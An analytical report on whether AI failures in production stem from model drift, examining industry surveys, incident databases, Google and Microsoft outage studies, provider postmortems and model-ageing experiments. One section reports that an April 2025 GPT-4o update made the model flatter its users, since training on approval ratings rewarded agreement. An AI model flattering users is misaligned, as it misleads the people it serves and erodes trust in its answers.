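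Appen's own explanation also suggests a cause other than decay. In the article AIwire carried, Si Chen, Appen's head of strategy, suggests that companies have moved from simple projects on structured data, such as tables, to generative AI projects on unstructured data, such as documents, which often need expert knowledge to prepare. If she is right, average accuracy fell because companies started projects with harder data, and it would have fallen even if every older dataset were still as accurate as it was in 2021. Chen offers this as a likely reason, but the survey did not test it.

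The comparison between years has another weakness. Appen's 2022 results came from 504 interviews in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Germany, but its 2024 survey covered only the United States. VentureBeat labels the accuracy series as American, so Appen may have excluded the other countries from the trend. If so, the 2022 figure is based on fewer than 504 interviews.

The survey result most relevant to drift is that 86% of companies retrain or update their models at least once a quarter. BigDATAwire reports Appen's interpretation that companies badly want fresh data as accuracy declines. But a company might retrain because its model has drifted, because an update is scheduled, or because it has a new product to cover. VentureBeat also describes updates as becoming more frequent, yet Appen reported in 2022 that 90% of companies retrained more than quarterly. The two figures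 don't show an increase, and because the surveys differ in wording and countries, they don't establish a decline either.

Appen's deployment figures suggest that many AI projects fail for reasons other than drift. On average, 47.4% of companies' AI projects reached deployment in 2024, and 47.3% of deployed projects showed a meaningful return on investment. Multiplying the two implies that about 22% of projects did both and 78% did not. About two-thirds of that 78% were never deployed, so model drift could not have been the reason. This estimate is rough, because both figures are averages over companies and some of the undeployed projects may still launch.

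Monte Carlo sells data observability software, which monitors a company's data for faults. In April 2024 it commissioned Wakefield Research to survey 200 data professionals. Milligan (2024), who leads public relations at Monte Carlo, presents the results in *2024 State of Reliable AI Survey*. Of the respondents, 68% were not completely confident in the data behind their AI applications, and two-thirds had suffered a data incident in the previous six months that cost at least $100,000. About 70% of data leaders said that finding an incident took more than four hours.

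"Not completely confident" describes even someone who would trust 95% of the records. The incidents are more informative, because many of them were probably pipeline faults. But a table that fails to update can ruin a sales report without involving an AI model, and the published results don't separate incidents that reached a model from those that didn't. They also don't report how many models got worse as a result.

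Even the safeguards figure is uncertain. Milligan writes that 54% of data teams depend on manual testing "if they've implemented any data quality tactics at all", which seems to include teams with no tests. In APMdigest's *Data Leaders Doubt That Their Data Is AI-Ready*, the same 54% depend "exclusively on manual testing". The difference matters because a team that checks its data by hand every morning is much better placed when a feed breaks than a team with no tests.

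Barr Moses, Monte Carlo's chief executive, concluded that companies should give top priority to automated approaches such as data observability. Appen reported that over 90% of its respondents wanted an outside partner for their data. Companies outside the data industry also emphasise needs that their own products meet. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, found in *92% of organizations have invested in AI* (2026) that 78% of organisations had AI projects that had failed or were stuck in a pilot. Its chief executive called this "a workforce design problem".

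All three could be right about part of the problem, and a company that believes bad data ruins AI has a good reason to sell better data. The bias comes mainly from the questions. Respondents to a survey about data will report data problems, because they have few ways to report that interest rates rose or that a provider replaced the model.

### How Radixweb arrived at 6.5%

Unlike Appen and Monte Carlo, Radixweb published a share for drift itself. It asked "75+ practitioners" running AI in production where and how their systems had failed. They answered in their own words and also chose from predefined options. Radixweb then divided what it calls "total citations" among six categories. The counts in the right-hand column were calculated for this report from Radixweb's published percentages.

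| Category | Published share | Count that fits a total of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow integration failure | 31.2% | 24 |
| Data quality and cleanliness | 22.1% | 17 |
| Model inaccuracy and lack of trust | 15.6% | 12 |
| AI as a one-time project, with no maintenance | 14.3% | 11 |
| Silent failure, with no monitoring | 10.4% | 8 |
| Technical model drift | 6.5% | 5 |

All six percentages match whole counts out of 77, and no other total below 154 fits them all. Radixweb also mentions "110+" distinct failures, but the percentages can't be shares of those failures unless there were at least 154. Most likely, 77 practitioners were each counted once, under one category. If so, the table includes only one cause for anyone who described two failures with different causes.

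On this reading, the 6.5% is five of the 77 people, and one more would have raised it to 7.8%. Even a random sample of 77 practitioners would give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 14%, and this sample was not random, because Radixweb invited people to share their experiences of failure. The people it quotes include the head of a digital marketing firm, the founder of a bookkeeping service and a designer of exam materials, so it is hard to say which population the 77 could represent.

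In its key findings, Radixweb presents a share of citations as a share of failures: "Just 6% of failures are caused by technical model drift". In its table, it calls drift a secondary contributor and rarely the root cause. This is hard to accept because several of the failures it lists under other headings are cases of drift.

In the maintenance category, Pragati Awasthi, who teaches production AI systems at Drexel University, describes models that become liabilities within a year "because the world changed and the model didn't". This is model drift. In any other case where missing maintenance did harm, something around the model must also have changed.

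The monitoring category contains an even clearer case. Aigars Pilmanis runs a platform that analyses options, which are contracts to buy or sell an asset at a set price. A model trained on four years of options data was 91% accurate when tested on past data, but when interest rates rose sharply in 2022, it kept producing confident signals from patterns that no longer existed. Radixweb puts this case of concept drift under missing monitoring, even though it writes that the model "drifted because reality moved and nothing in the system caught it".

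If maintenance, monitoring and drift all count as decay, the total is 11 + 8 + 5, or 24 of 77 answers. That is 31.2%, the same share as workflow integration, Radixweb's top category. Decay is therefore either the rarest kind of failure or tied for the most common, depending on which categories it includes.

The 31.2% is no better as an estimate of drift. It is too high if some of the 19 maintenance and monitoring cases were pipeline faults or systems that had never worked. For example, the shoe categories could have gone wrong because someone renamed a field in the product database. The figure is too low if the other 53 answers include decay, and some probably do. Under workflow integration, Radixweb describes models that start failing when "a policy changes, a data source moves, a workflow evolves" and no one knows who should fix them. A policy change can be concept drift, and a moved data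 source can cause a pipeline fault.

The data category also combines different kinds of failure. Ryan Klein, whose marketing firm manages over 75 million records, reports software that stored the wrong identifiers, so that every later report matched the wrong data, and weekly jobs that crashed for months while marked as successful. Both are pipeline faults. He also describes an AI agent that found the right rule in the company's knowledge base but did not follow it, which is a fault in the agent's behaviour, whatever the state of the data. Kevin Thomas, the founder of the bookkeeping service, says accuracy can fall from 98% in a controlled setting to between 15% and 20% on a company's real ledgers. That drop could occur without any change over time, because the test data were cleaner than the real data.

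The category names may also have affected the answers. "No maintenance" refers to something the company failed to do and "technical model drift" to what happened to the model, so someone who had seen drift in a neglected model could truthfully choose either. The word "technical" may also have discouraged respondents from choosing drift when they could blame a manager or a process.

Practitioners can report only the failures they have noticed. About 18% of the teams in Radixweb's report had continuous monitoring and retraining, and more than half maintained their AI on an ad hoc basis or not at all. A team that never compares predictions with outcomes may not notice that its model has drifted badly, but it will know if employees refuse to use a tool. This would make drift look rarer relative to workflow problems than it is.

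These maintenance figures and Appen's finding that 86% of companies update their models at least quarterly could both be true, although they seem to conflict. The samples are very different, but even the same companies could fit both findings, because a team that updates a model four times a year only in response to complaints is maintaining it ad hoc.

Radixweb's commercial interests are mixed. The company sells workflow integration, data planning, monitoring and maintenance, so it benefits from the message that better models are not the answer. But in the same publication it advises clients to justify maintenance spending to their boards as "Model Insurance" against "data drift and market shifts". That sales argument would be weaker if drift caused only 6.5% of failures.

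### Comparing the categories

The table below compares each organisation's categories with the mechanisms defined earlier. Appen and Monte Carlo did not publish lists of causes, so the table uses their main findings.

| Source | Category or finding | Mechanism it may contain | What kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Leaders misunderstand the problem | None, the model suits the wrong task from the start | Organisational condition |
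| RAND | Unsuitable data | None, the model is weak from the start | Defect at launch |
| RAND | Pursuit of new technology | None | Organisational condition |
| RAND | Too little infrastructure | Pipeline fault or serving fault | Organisational condition |
| RAND | Problem too hard for current AI | None | Limit of the model |
| Appen | Less accurate data | Pipeline fault, if live data are affected | Defect at launch or mechanism |
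| Appen | Data management bottlenecks | None, though they can delay retraining | Organisational condition |
| Milligan, for Monte Carlo | Costly data incidents | Pipeline fault | Mechanism |
| Milligan, for Monte Carlo | Reliance on manual testing | Any pipeline fault that the tests miss | Organisational condition |
| Radixweb | Workflow integration | Often none, sometimes concept drift or pipeline fault | Organisational condition |
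| Radixweb | Data quality | Pipeline fault or data drift | Defect at launch or mechanism |
| Radixweb | Model inaccuracy and lack of trust | Any | Symptom |
| Radixweb | No maintenance | Data drift, concept drift or pipeline fault | Organisational condition |
| Radixweb | No monitoring | Any | Organisational condition |
| Radixweb | Technical model drift | Data drift or concept drift | Mechanism |

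None of the four reports has a category for provider updates. This is a serious gap because 49% of the respondents in Monte Carlo's survey used hosted models from companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If a provider replaced a model overnight and a customer's support chatbot started giving worse answers, a practitioner filling in Radixweb's form would probably choose model inaccuracy, or perhaps missing monitoring. The reports also have no separate category for serving faults.

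Pipeline faults could fall under nine of the fifteen rows, seven that list them by name and two marked "any". Adding up the rows that mention data would therefore not give a share for pipeline faults, and comparing "data quality" across the four sources would mean comparing untidy training labels with broken feeds.

### What a valid attribution would need

To estimate what share of failures drift causes, researchers would first have to define which failures to count. They could count every case in one year in which a deployed model at any of 50 named companies lost more than five points of accuracy. They would have to find these cases themselves, by scoring old predictions against ground truth, or they would miss failures that nobody noticed. They would also have to count each failure only once, even if several people reported it.

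They would then need written rules for assigning causes. For example, they might record concept drift only when the correct answers for the same inputs have changed, and a pipeline fault only when the recorded inputs differ from the real ones. Under these rules, Pilmanis's options model would count as a case of drift whether or not anyone had been watching it.

At least two coders should apply the rules independently, and the researchers should publish how often the coders agreed. The simple agreement rate can be misleadingly high when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each label 10 of 100 failures as drift, but only 5 of these are the same cases. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither labelled as drift, or 90% of cases. By chance, they would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1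 would be perfect agreement. If the researchers published only a drift share of 10%, readers would not know that the coders disagreed about half of the cases each had labelled as drift.

The rules must also allow more than one cause per failure. The coders could record the mechanism in one field and the organisational conditions in another, so that the options model would appear as both concept drift and missing monitoring. The shares would then add up to more than 100%, as they should when failures have several causes. If the shares had to total 100%, the analyst would have to choose one cause for each failure, and those choices would determine how common drift appears.

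Finally, the coders need records of what changed, such as the saved inputs, model versions and server logs that engineers draw on for published fault reports. Coussons's client may have none, because it had no monitoring when the model's accuracy fell. The coders would then have to record the mechanism as "unknown", which is not one of Radixweb's six categories.

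## Incident records and published postmortems

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is an open collection of documented cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford's AI Index uses it as the main source for its yearly count of incidents. In the 2024 index, Reuel reports 123 incidents for 2023, 32.3% more than in 2022. Stanford HAI's 2025 index lists 233 for 2024, and its 2026 index lists 362 for 2025.

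Editors keep adding older cases, so a year's total can grow after the index publishes it. The 2025 index describes the 2024 total of 233 as a 56.4% increase, which implies that the 2023 total had risen from 123 to about 149. Comparing the published totals, 123 and 233, gives an increase of 89%.

### Why the database can't give a rate of drift

The rate of drift can't be calculated from the database, which contains neither the number of deployed models that drifted nor the number in use. Incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, but if the number of deployed AI systems doubled over the same period, incidents per system fell by 22%. Reuel attributes the earlier growth to wider use of AI and greater awareness of its misuse, and warns that reporting has also improved.

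Many of the incidents don't involve a model that changed. The 2026 index describes three from 2025. In one, fraudsters used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans that they were in a relationship with him. In another, scammers cloned the website of Joann, a bankrupt fabric retailer. In both cases the AI worked as the criminals intended. The third involved a provider update. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic and violent messages shortly after a system update that relaxed its safety filters. xAI called it a failure of content controls, while critics blamed the decision to weaken them.

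Many cases of drift would never reach the AI Incident Database. If a lender's model slowly starts to reject more good applicants, each applicant sees only one rejection, and journalists have nothing to report. Stanford HAI notes that the database favours English-language media and highly visible incidents, because human editors review each submission and most sources are public reports. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically scans news in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for the whole of 2025.

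In the survey that the AI Index now runs with McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among those with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%. So failures may have become more frequent at companies that already had them, without spreading to others. However, the survey excludes China and depends on what executives know.

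The index doesn't divide its incident totals by technical cause. This would be hard to do from news stories, which usually describe what a chatbot wrote but rarely include the server or model version that produced it. Engineers at the companies that run the chatbots have that information.

### Outages in a Google pipeline

In *How ML Breaks* (2020), Google engineers Papasian and Underwood drew on almost 15 years of experience to examine outages in one of the company's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, which continuously processed new data and updated its models. They classified each outage by whether machine learning was at fault and by whether the fault came from the distributed nature of the system, in which many computers shared the work. They concluded that machine learning was not the main factor in most of the outages, which had more to do with the pipeline being distributed.

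The study's figures come from other engineers. Huyen (2022), in notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of the study's 96 outages (62.5%) had causes not directly related to machine learning. McGlohon (2021), a Google colleague, gives 30% as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems" in the slides *Demystifying ML in Production*. Huyen's figures leave 37.5% for machine learning, compared with McGlohon's 30%. McGlohon may have used a narrower definition.

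Ordinary distributed-systems faults therefore accounted for about 40% of the outages. The engineers made two separate classifications, so an outage could count as both a distributed-systems and a machine-learning outage, or as neither. The share that was neither could range from 30%, if McGlohon's groups didn't overlap, to 60%, if every machine-learning outage was also a distributed-systems one.

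We also can't tell from these figures how often drift was involved. Huyen's two main non-ML causes are scheduler errors and data pipeline faults, such as joining data from several sources incorrectly. A bad join can ruin a model's predictions directly, and a scheduler error can do so indirectly. Suppose the scheduler jams and the pipeline stops retraining a model that predicts which advertisements people will click. The old model stays in service for two weeks while people's interests change. Its predictions get worse because of concept drift, but the root cause is the scheduler, and an engineer could correctly classify the outage as unrelated to machine learning. McGlohon describes the first part of this sequence, saying that without safeguards, a fault means that either no new models or bad ones reach users, and predictions get worse.

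Huyen goes further and writes that internal errors cause "a large percentage" of what looks like data drift on monitoring charts. Her examples include missing values that software fills in wrongly, the wrong model version, and app bugs that force users to change their behaviour. Her claim is plausible, but she gives no figure.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. It covers one pipeline at one company, and it ended before companies began selling access to large language models widely. It also covers outages, which engineers notice and write up, so it was less likely to include a slow loss of accuracy. And because the pipeline kept retraining its models, drift had less time to build up than it would in a bank's credit model left unchanged for three years.

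Huyen expected ordinary software failures to make up a smaller share of all failures as tools improved. Vardhan (2026) later claimed in *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* that most failures lie outside the model, referring to analyses "across the industry" but giving no counts. A study of Microsoft's records offers better evidence.

### Incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services

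*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. The services included Azure OpenAI, through which companies use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's computers. The researchers drew general statistics from hundreds of thousands of incidents. To study causes, they selected a much smaller set of high-severity incidents that had a detailed root-cause analysis, and left out false alarms. Company policy kept them from publishing the exact numbers.

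Two of the researchers read these incidents and assigned one root cause to each:

| Root cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Faulty graphics chips return gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers run too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code bug | 21.5% | Software accepts a badly formatted training file |
| Customer's usage | 14.1% | A customer's inefficient queries overload a processor |
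| Operating error | 12.7% | An operator uses expired credentials |

None of the five categories is drift. One is customers' usage, and the other four, which add up to 85.9%, are faults that any cloud service can have. This doesn't show that drift caused none of the incidents or that it rarely harms these services. If a retailer's customers start asking its chatbot about a new product line and get poor answers, the retailer may notice, but Microsoft would have no reason to open a high-severity incident because its servers are still working normally.

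In the study, "degraded performance" means slow or failing services, not worse answers, and it describes 49.8% of the incidents. Another 35.7% were failures to deploy models or resources. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, either low-quality responses (10.7% of all incidents) or faults in the filters that block harmful content (3.8%). The published shares of causes cover all these incidents together, so we can't use them to determine why the answers got worse in the 10.7%. Chen and colleagues list faulty hardware, misconfiguration, code defects and misuse as possible reasons for unexpected output.

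Unlike the industry surveys, the study reports how well its coders agreed. Cohen's kappa for root causes was 0.93, close to perfect. But the researchers repeated the labelling several times and kept the round with the best agreement, so the first independent round was probably less consistent. When an incident fitted several categories, they recorded only the most prominent cause, which hides combinations such as a hardware fault that a bad setting made worse.

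People such as customers and engineers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Automatic monitors found the rest, but 11.0% of the generative AI incidents they raised were false alarms, compared with 3.8% elsewhere. Chen and colleagues point out that nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. A monitor that tracks response times and error codes will record a fluent wrong answer as a success. Invalid output was often reported by users.

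Incidents also took about 72% longer to resolve than those in other services, averaging 1.12 time units compared with 0.65. The length of a unit is confidential. Engineers often restored the service without correcting the original fault. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but only 7.6% of incidents were resolved with a code fix. Engineers resolved 15.2% by rolling back to an earlier version, and 19.7% resolved on their own.

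### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users combined several changes, which were meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI writes that each had looked beneficial on its own. It released them together in these steps:

- Thursday 24 April: the rollout began.
- Friday 25 April: the rollout was complete.
- Sunday 27 April: after two days of watching usage and user feedback, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery.
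- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI doesn't give the share of traffic affected, but the update would have reached nearly everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT once the rollout was complete. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from the same week, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week but not how many of them used this model.

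Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared questions, looked fine, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. But one of the A/B test's measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update's new training signal used. If users tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will become more agreeable and also do better in the test. OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem. It had also given users' approval more weight than its expert testers' doubts.

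The two statements explain the cause differently. In the first, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer account, published on 2 May, it described feedback as one of several changes that "may have played a part", and called this an early assessment. Someone compiling a database of causes would record a single cause from the first statement, but a combination that OpenAI had not yet confirmed from the second.

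The repair added to the instability because, within a week, a regular user could have used the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and then the old model again. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so a business that saw its chatbot's tone change that Friday would at first have had little reason to suspect the model.

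### Anthropic's three serving faults

The faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 took much longer to find. Anthropic describes three overlapping faults.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share grew, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

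A fault that affects a small share of requests can reach many users because each person sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of being affected at least once. The chances were not independent, because once a request had gone to a wrong server, that user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had a much worse experience than the average suggests. Access through other companies was less affected, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

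The second fault, a server misconfiguration that put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers, began on 25 August. In an early notice quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 gave lower-quality answers from 17:30 on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August, or 56.5 hours. Sonnet 4 had the problem until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change.

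The third fault was the bug in the shortcut for finding the most probable words, which Anthropic exposed when it removed its old workaround. Engineers reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug, for Opus 3 on 12 September. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic doesn't give the share of traffic affected by the second or third fault.

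Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. Complaints began in early August but looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, as complaints became more frequent. When they rose sharply on 29 August, its staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change. Each fault affected different models and platforms at different rates, so some users reported serious problems while others saw none.

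Anthropic tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these methods missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted word may not change the final score. The evaluations were also noisy. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and engineers test it with 1,000 new ones. Chance alone will typically move the score by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the requests go to a wrong server and all of those answers are wrong, the score falls by only about 0.6 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation, because engineers could not freely read the conversations in which the faults had occurred.

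A test that never passed through the faulty traffic system would also miss the routing fault. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. The first fix for the routing fault came on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and reached all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September, 42 days after the fault began. Anthropic declared the whole incident resolved in its status log on 17 September.

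### Claude Code in 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published a similar account of problems with its programming assistant, this time caused by three changes to the product. The Decoder reports that Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March 2026 because some users were waiting too long for answers. Anthropic reversed this on 7 April, after 34 days, according to its account as quoted in a summary on the website gu-log (2026). The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug that kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April, after 15 days. The third, an instruction to keep answers short, lasted from 16 to 20 April.

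Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems. Again, the complaints were hard to tell apart from ordinary feedback, and several changes affected different groups at different times. InfoQ gives more specific reasons why the problems were hard to reproduce. Anthropic's staff were using different builds of Claude Code from its customers. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which a short automated test would not normally include. The evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the new instruction. The API, which lets other software connect directly to Anthropic's models, was not affected, so a test through it would have found nothing wrong.

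Outside the company, Stella Laurenzo published an audit based on 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). She found that Claude had moved from studying code first towards editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she describes are close to what the three changes would produce. From her records, users could tell that the assistant had changed, but they needed Anthropic's account of its settings and code to learn why.

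Faults that stop a service altogether are much easier to notice. In two ChatGPT incidents in 2026, users got error messages instead of plausible answers. On 12 February, a routine deployment caused many servers to reject requests, and successful requests fell by about 35% at the worst point. OpenAI reports that the service recovered within 20 minutes. On 25 July, an incompatible configuration update disrupted ChatGPT twice, and OpenAI restored all services about three hours after the first errors.

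### A shop's demand model

The companies in these cases built or ran the models themselves, which put them in a stronger position than most businesses that use a prediction model. Huyen describes a company that paid consultants to build a model to predict how many of each grocery item it would need the following week. The model worked well at first, but a year later its results were getting worse. It kept overestimating demand for some items, which expired on the shelves, and underestimating demand for others, so the company lost sales. Staff corrected the predictions by hand until the errors became so large that the company could no longer use the model.

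Huyen presents this as an example of a model getting worse with age, and the cause may well have been concept drift, since shoppers' habits can change a great deal in a year. But a supplier that changed its product codes, or a shop that stopped sending its sales figures, could have produced much the same errors. The company had no team of its own to maintain the model. Huyen heard the story from an executive, and it does not include an investigation. The case is useful mainly because the first sign of trouble was financial. By the time the company saw the losses, the evidence needed to distinguish drift from a pipeline fault may already have been gone.

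### Causes, signals and delays

The table gives the time from the start of each failure to its repair. Anthropic's third fault of 2025 has two possible durations because the company's account gives both 25 and 26 August as the start date.

| Case | Cause | First signal | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | Provider update, probably several changes combined | Usage data and user feedback | About 5 days |
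| Claude requests sent to wrong servers, August 2025 | Serving fault, made worse by a traffic change | User reports | 30 days to first fix, 42 on Anthropic's own platform |
| Corrupted words in Claude's answers, August 2025 | Serving fault | User reports | Under 3 days for Opus 4.1, 8 for Sonnet 4 |
| Claude's word-selection bug, August 2025 | Serving fault | User reports, at least for Opus 3 | 9 or 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 17 or 18 for Opus 3 |
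| Claude Code, less reasoning, March 2026 | Provider update | User reports | 34 days |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning, March 2026 | Provider update with a serving fault | User reports | 15 days |
| Claude Code, short answers, April 2026 | Provider update | User reports | 4 days |
| ChatGPT outage, February 2026 | Faulty deployment | Rejected requests | 20 minutes |
| ChatGPT outage, July 2026 | Configuration update | Error messages | About 3 hours |
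| Grocery demand model | Unknown, possibly concept drift | Waste and lost sales | Never repaired in Huyen's account |

In every case where a provider's answers got worse, the provider learned of it at least partly from users. This agrees with Underwood (2021), *ML Outage Fable*, in which one of the two engineers behind the Google study explains that model quality in such systems is hard to monitor, so many incidents first come to light in public.

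But the table depends on which failures companies choose to describe. A company is more likely to publish a postmortem when many customers have complained, when it has found a cause, and when it has already fixed the problem. Anthropic says it does not usually share this much technical detail about its systems. If a company's own tests catch a fault within an hour, it has little need to publish anything, so the table may overstate the importance of user reports and the usual length of delays. Failures that nobody has noticed or explained are missing too, and some may have lasted far longer than 42 days.

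Slow drift is especially unlikely to appear in these records. Each of the provider cases began with a change that engineers could date and then undo or correct. When conditions change gradually after a credit model is deployed, there is no release to roll back and often no clear starting date, and the bank that owns the model has little reason to tell the public. The table contains seven cases of worse answers from provider updates or serving faults and only one possible case of concept drift, but for these reasons we can't use that ratio to judge which is more common.

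## Experiments on how models age

Researchers can study slow drift by replaying a deployment on old data, without waiting for a company to report it. Suppose a lender has kept ten years of loan records. A researcher trains a model on the records up to January 2018, freezes it, and tests it on the loans of each later month. The researcher repeats this with cutoffs in February 2018, March 2018 and so on, and averages the results by the model's age, which is the time since its training data ended. A single cutoff could mislead, since it might fall just before a recession.

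This retrospective ageing test isolates the effect of changing data. The weights stay fixed and the same code computes every score, so provider updates and serving faults can't explain a decline. Researchers also usually work from cleaned historical files, which removes most pipeline faults, but the files can still reflect past changes in record-keeping. American hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes in 2015, and a model that learned the old codes may do worse on later patients even if the patients are much the same.

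The test also doesn't account for companies retraining their models or people reacting to them. Criminals whose payments a fraud model blocks will try something else, but the criminals in a historical file were not responding to the model that the researcher is testing. An ageing test can therefore overstate the decline of models that companies maintain and understate the decline of models that people try to evade.

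### Vela and colleagues' 128 pairs

The most quoted figure on ageing comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), a paper in *Scientific Reports*. The researchers used 32 datasets: flight delays at 15 American airports, the closing prices of 11 stocks, patients' waits at four outpatient facilities of one hospital, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They tested ridge regression (a linear method), a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network on each dataset, making 128 pairs of model and dataset. They included only pairs in which the model at first explained roughly 70% to 90% of the variation, and only datasets without gaps or abrupt changes.

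They then simulated 20,000 deployments with random start dates and ages. Each model trained on one year of data, and the researchers compared its later error with its error at the time of training:

relative error at age dT = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

Here t₀ is the deployment date and MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between predictions and outcomes. A relative error of 1 means no change. Because the differences are squared, a relative error of 2 means the typical error is only about 41% larger, as when a delay forecast is off by 14 minutes instead of 10.

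The pairs aged in several ways:

- Gradual decline, in which the error rose no faster than a straight line and sometimes fell again.
- Sudden failure. A neural network forecast Basel's weather accurately for about a year and then broke down, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data.
- Growing variance, in which the typical error stayed fairly low but the gap between good and bad cases widened. A hospital that tracked only its average error could miss this.
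- Seasonal swings. Errors on flights and patient waits followed a 365-day cycle, although neither dataset showed obvious seasons.

Some models hardly aged. For patient waits and for weather, Vela and colleagues found pairs whose error remained virtually unchanged for several years.

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data, and that its true causes should be corrected in the models. The first claim goes too far, because a dataset can change enough to make some models inaccurate even if it never changes abruptly. A random forest, for example, predicts by averaging values from its training data. If a stock traded between $50 and $80 in the training year, the forest can't predict $100, even if the price climbs there smoothly, whereas ridge regression can. Vela and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results do show that the choice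 of model can determine whether a given change in the data does any harm.

### What the 91% counts

Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs (116 or 117 of them). They don't say how much worse a model had to get to count as degraded. Elsewhere they treat a model as accurate while its MSE stays below double the original value, but they apply that rule only to a chart of two sample datasets. The 91% could therefore include models whose errors grew by only a few per cent.

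The pairs were also not a sample of models in use. Airports and stocks supplied 26 of the 32 datasets, and a storm or a market slump can affect many of them at once, so the study contains far fewer than 128 independent tests. It included no chatbots, credit models or fraud models. Every model learned from a single year of data and then ran without retraining.

Sources gradually dropped these details as the number spread. In April 2023 NannyML (2023), a maker of monitoring software, still explained the datasets and the selection of pairs that performed well at first. Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* refers to "91% of cases" in its text but to models in its headline. Delos Intelligence's *AI Model Drift* (2026) claims that 91% of enterprise models lose significant accuracy within 12 months, and its headline says they fail silently. It credits "Evidently AI 2025" without giving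 a title and doesn't mention the 2022 study, though the number is probably the same one.

Vela and colleagues' results support none of the additions. The researchers did not examine any company's deployed models, set a threshold for a significant loss, or report how many pairs got worse within 12 months. Their weather network was still accurate at about 12 months. They also had no data on whether anyone was monitoring, which a claim about silent failure would need.

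### Photographs, patients and news

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, built a benchmark from five datasets and six tasks, which cover more of what companies use AI for. They trained models on an earlier period and scored them on held-out cases from that period and on all cases from a later one. For models trained in the ordinary way, the scores were:

| Task | Earlier period | Later period | Loss in points |
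|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student in a yearbook photo | 98.0% | 79.5% | 18.5 |
| Land use in a satellite image | 58.1% | 54.1% | 4.0 |
| Hospital readmission within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9% | 72.9% | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 9.0 |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 7.8 |

AUC is the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 50%. The other scores are accuracy.

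The average drop in the table is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, perhaps because their figure also covers other training methods. They tried 13 methods, several designed to withstand shifts in the data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

A model might do worse on a later period simply because that period contains harder cases. To check, Yao and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of both periods. If these models do well on the later cases, the drop is due to the passage of time rather than the difficulty of the cases.

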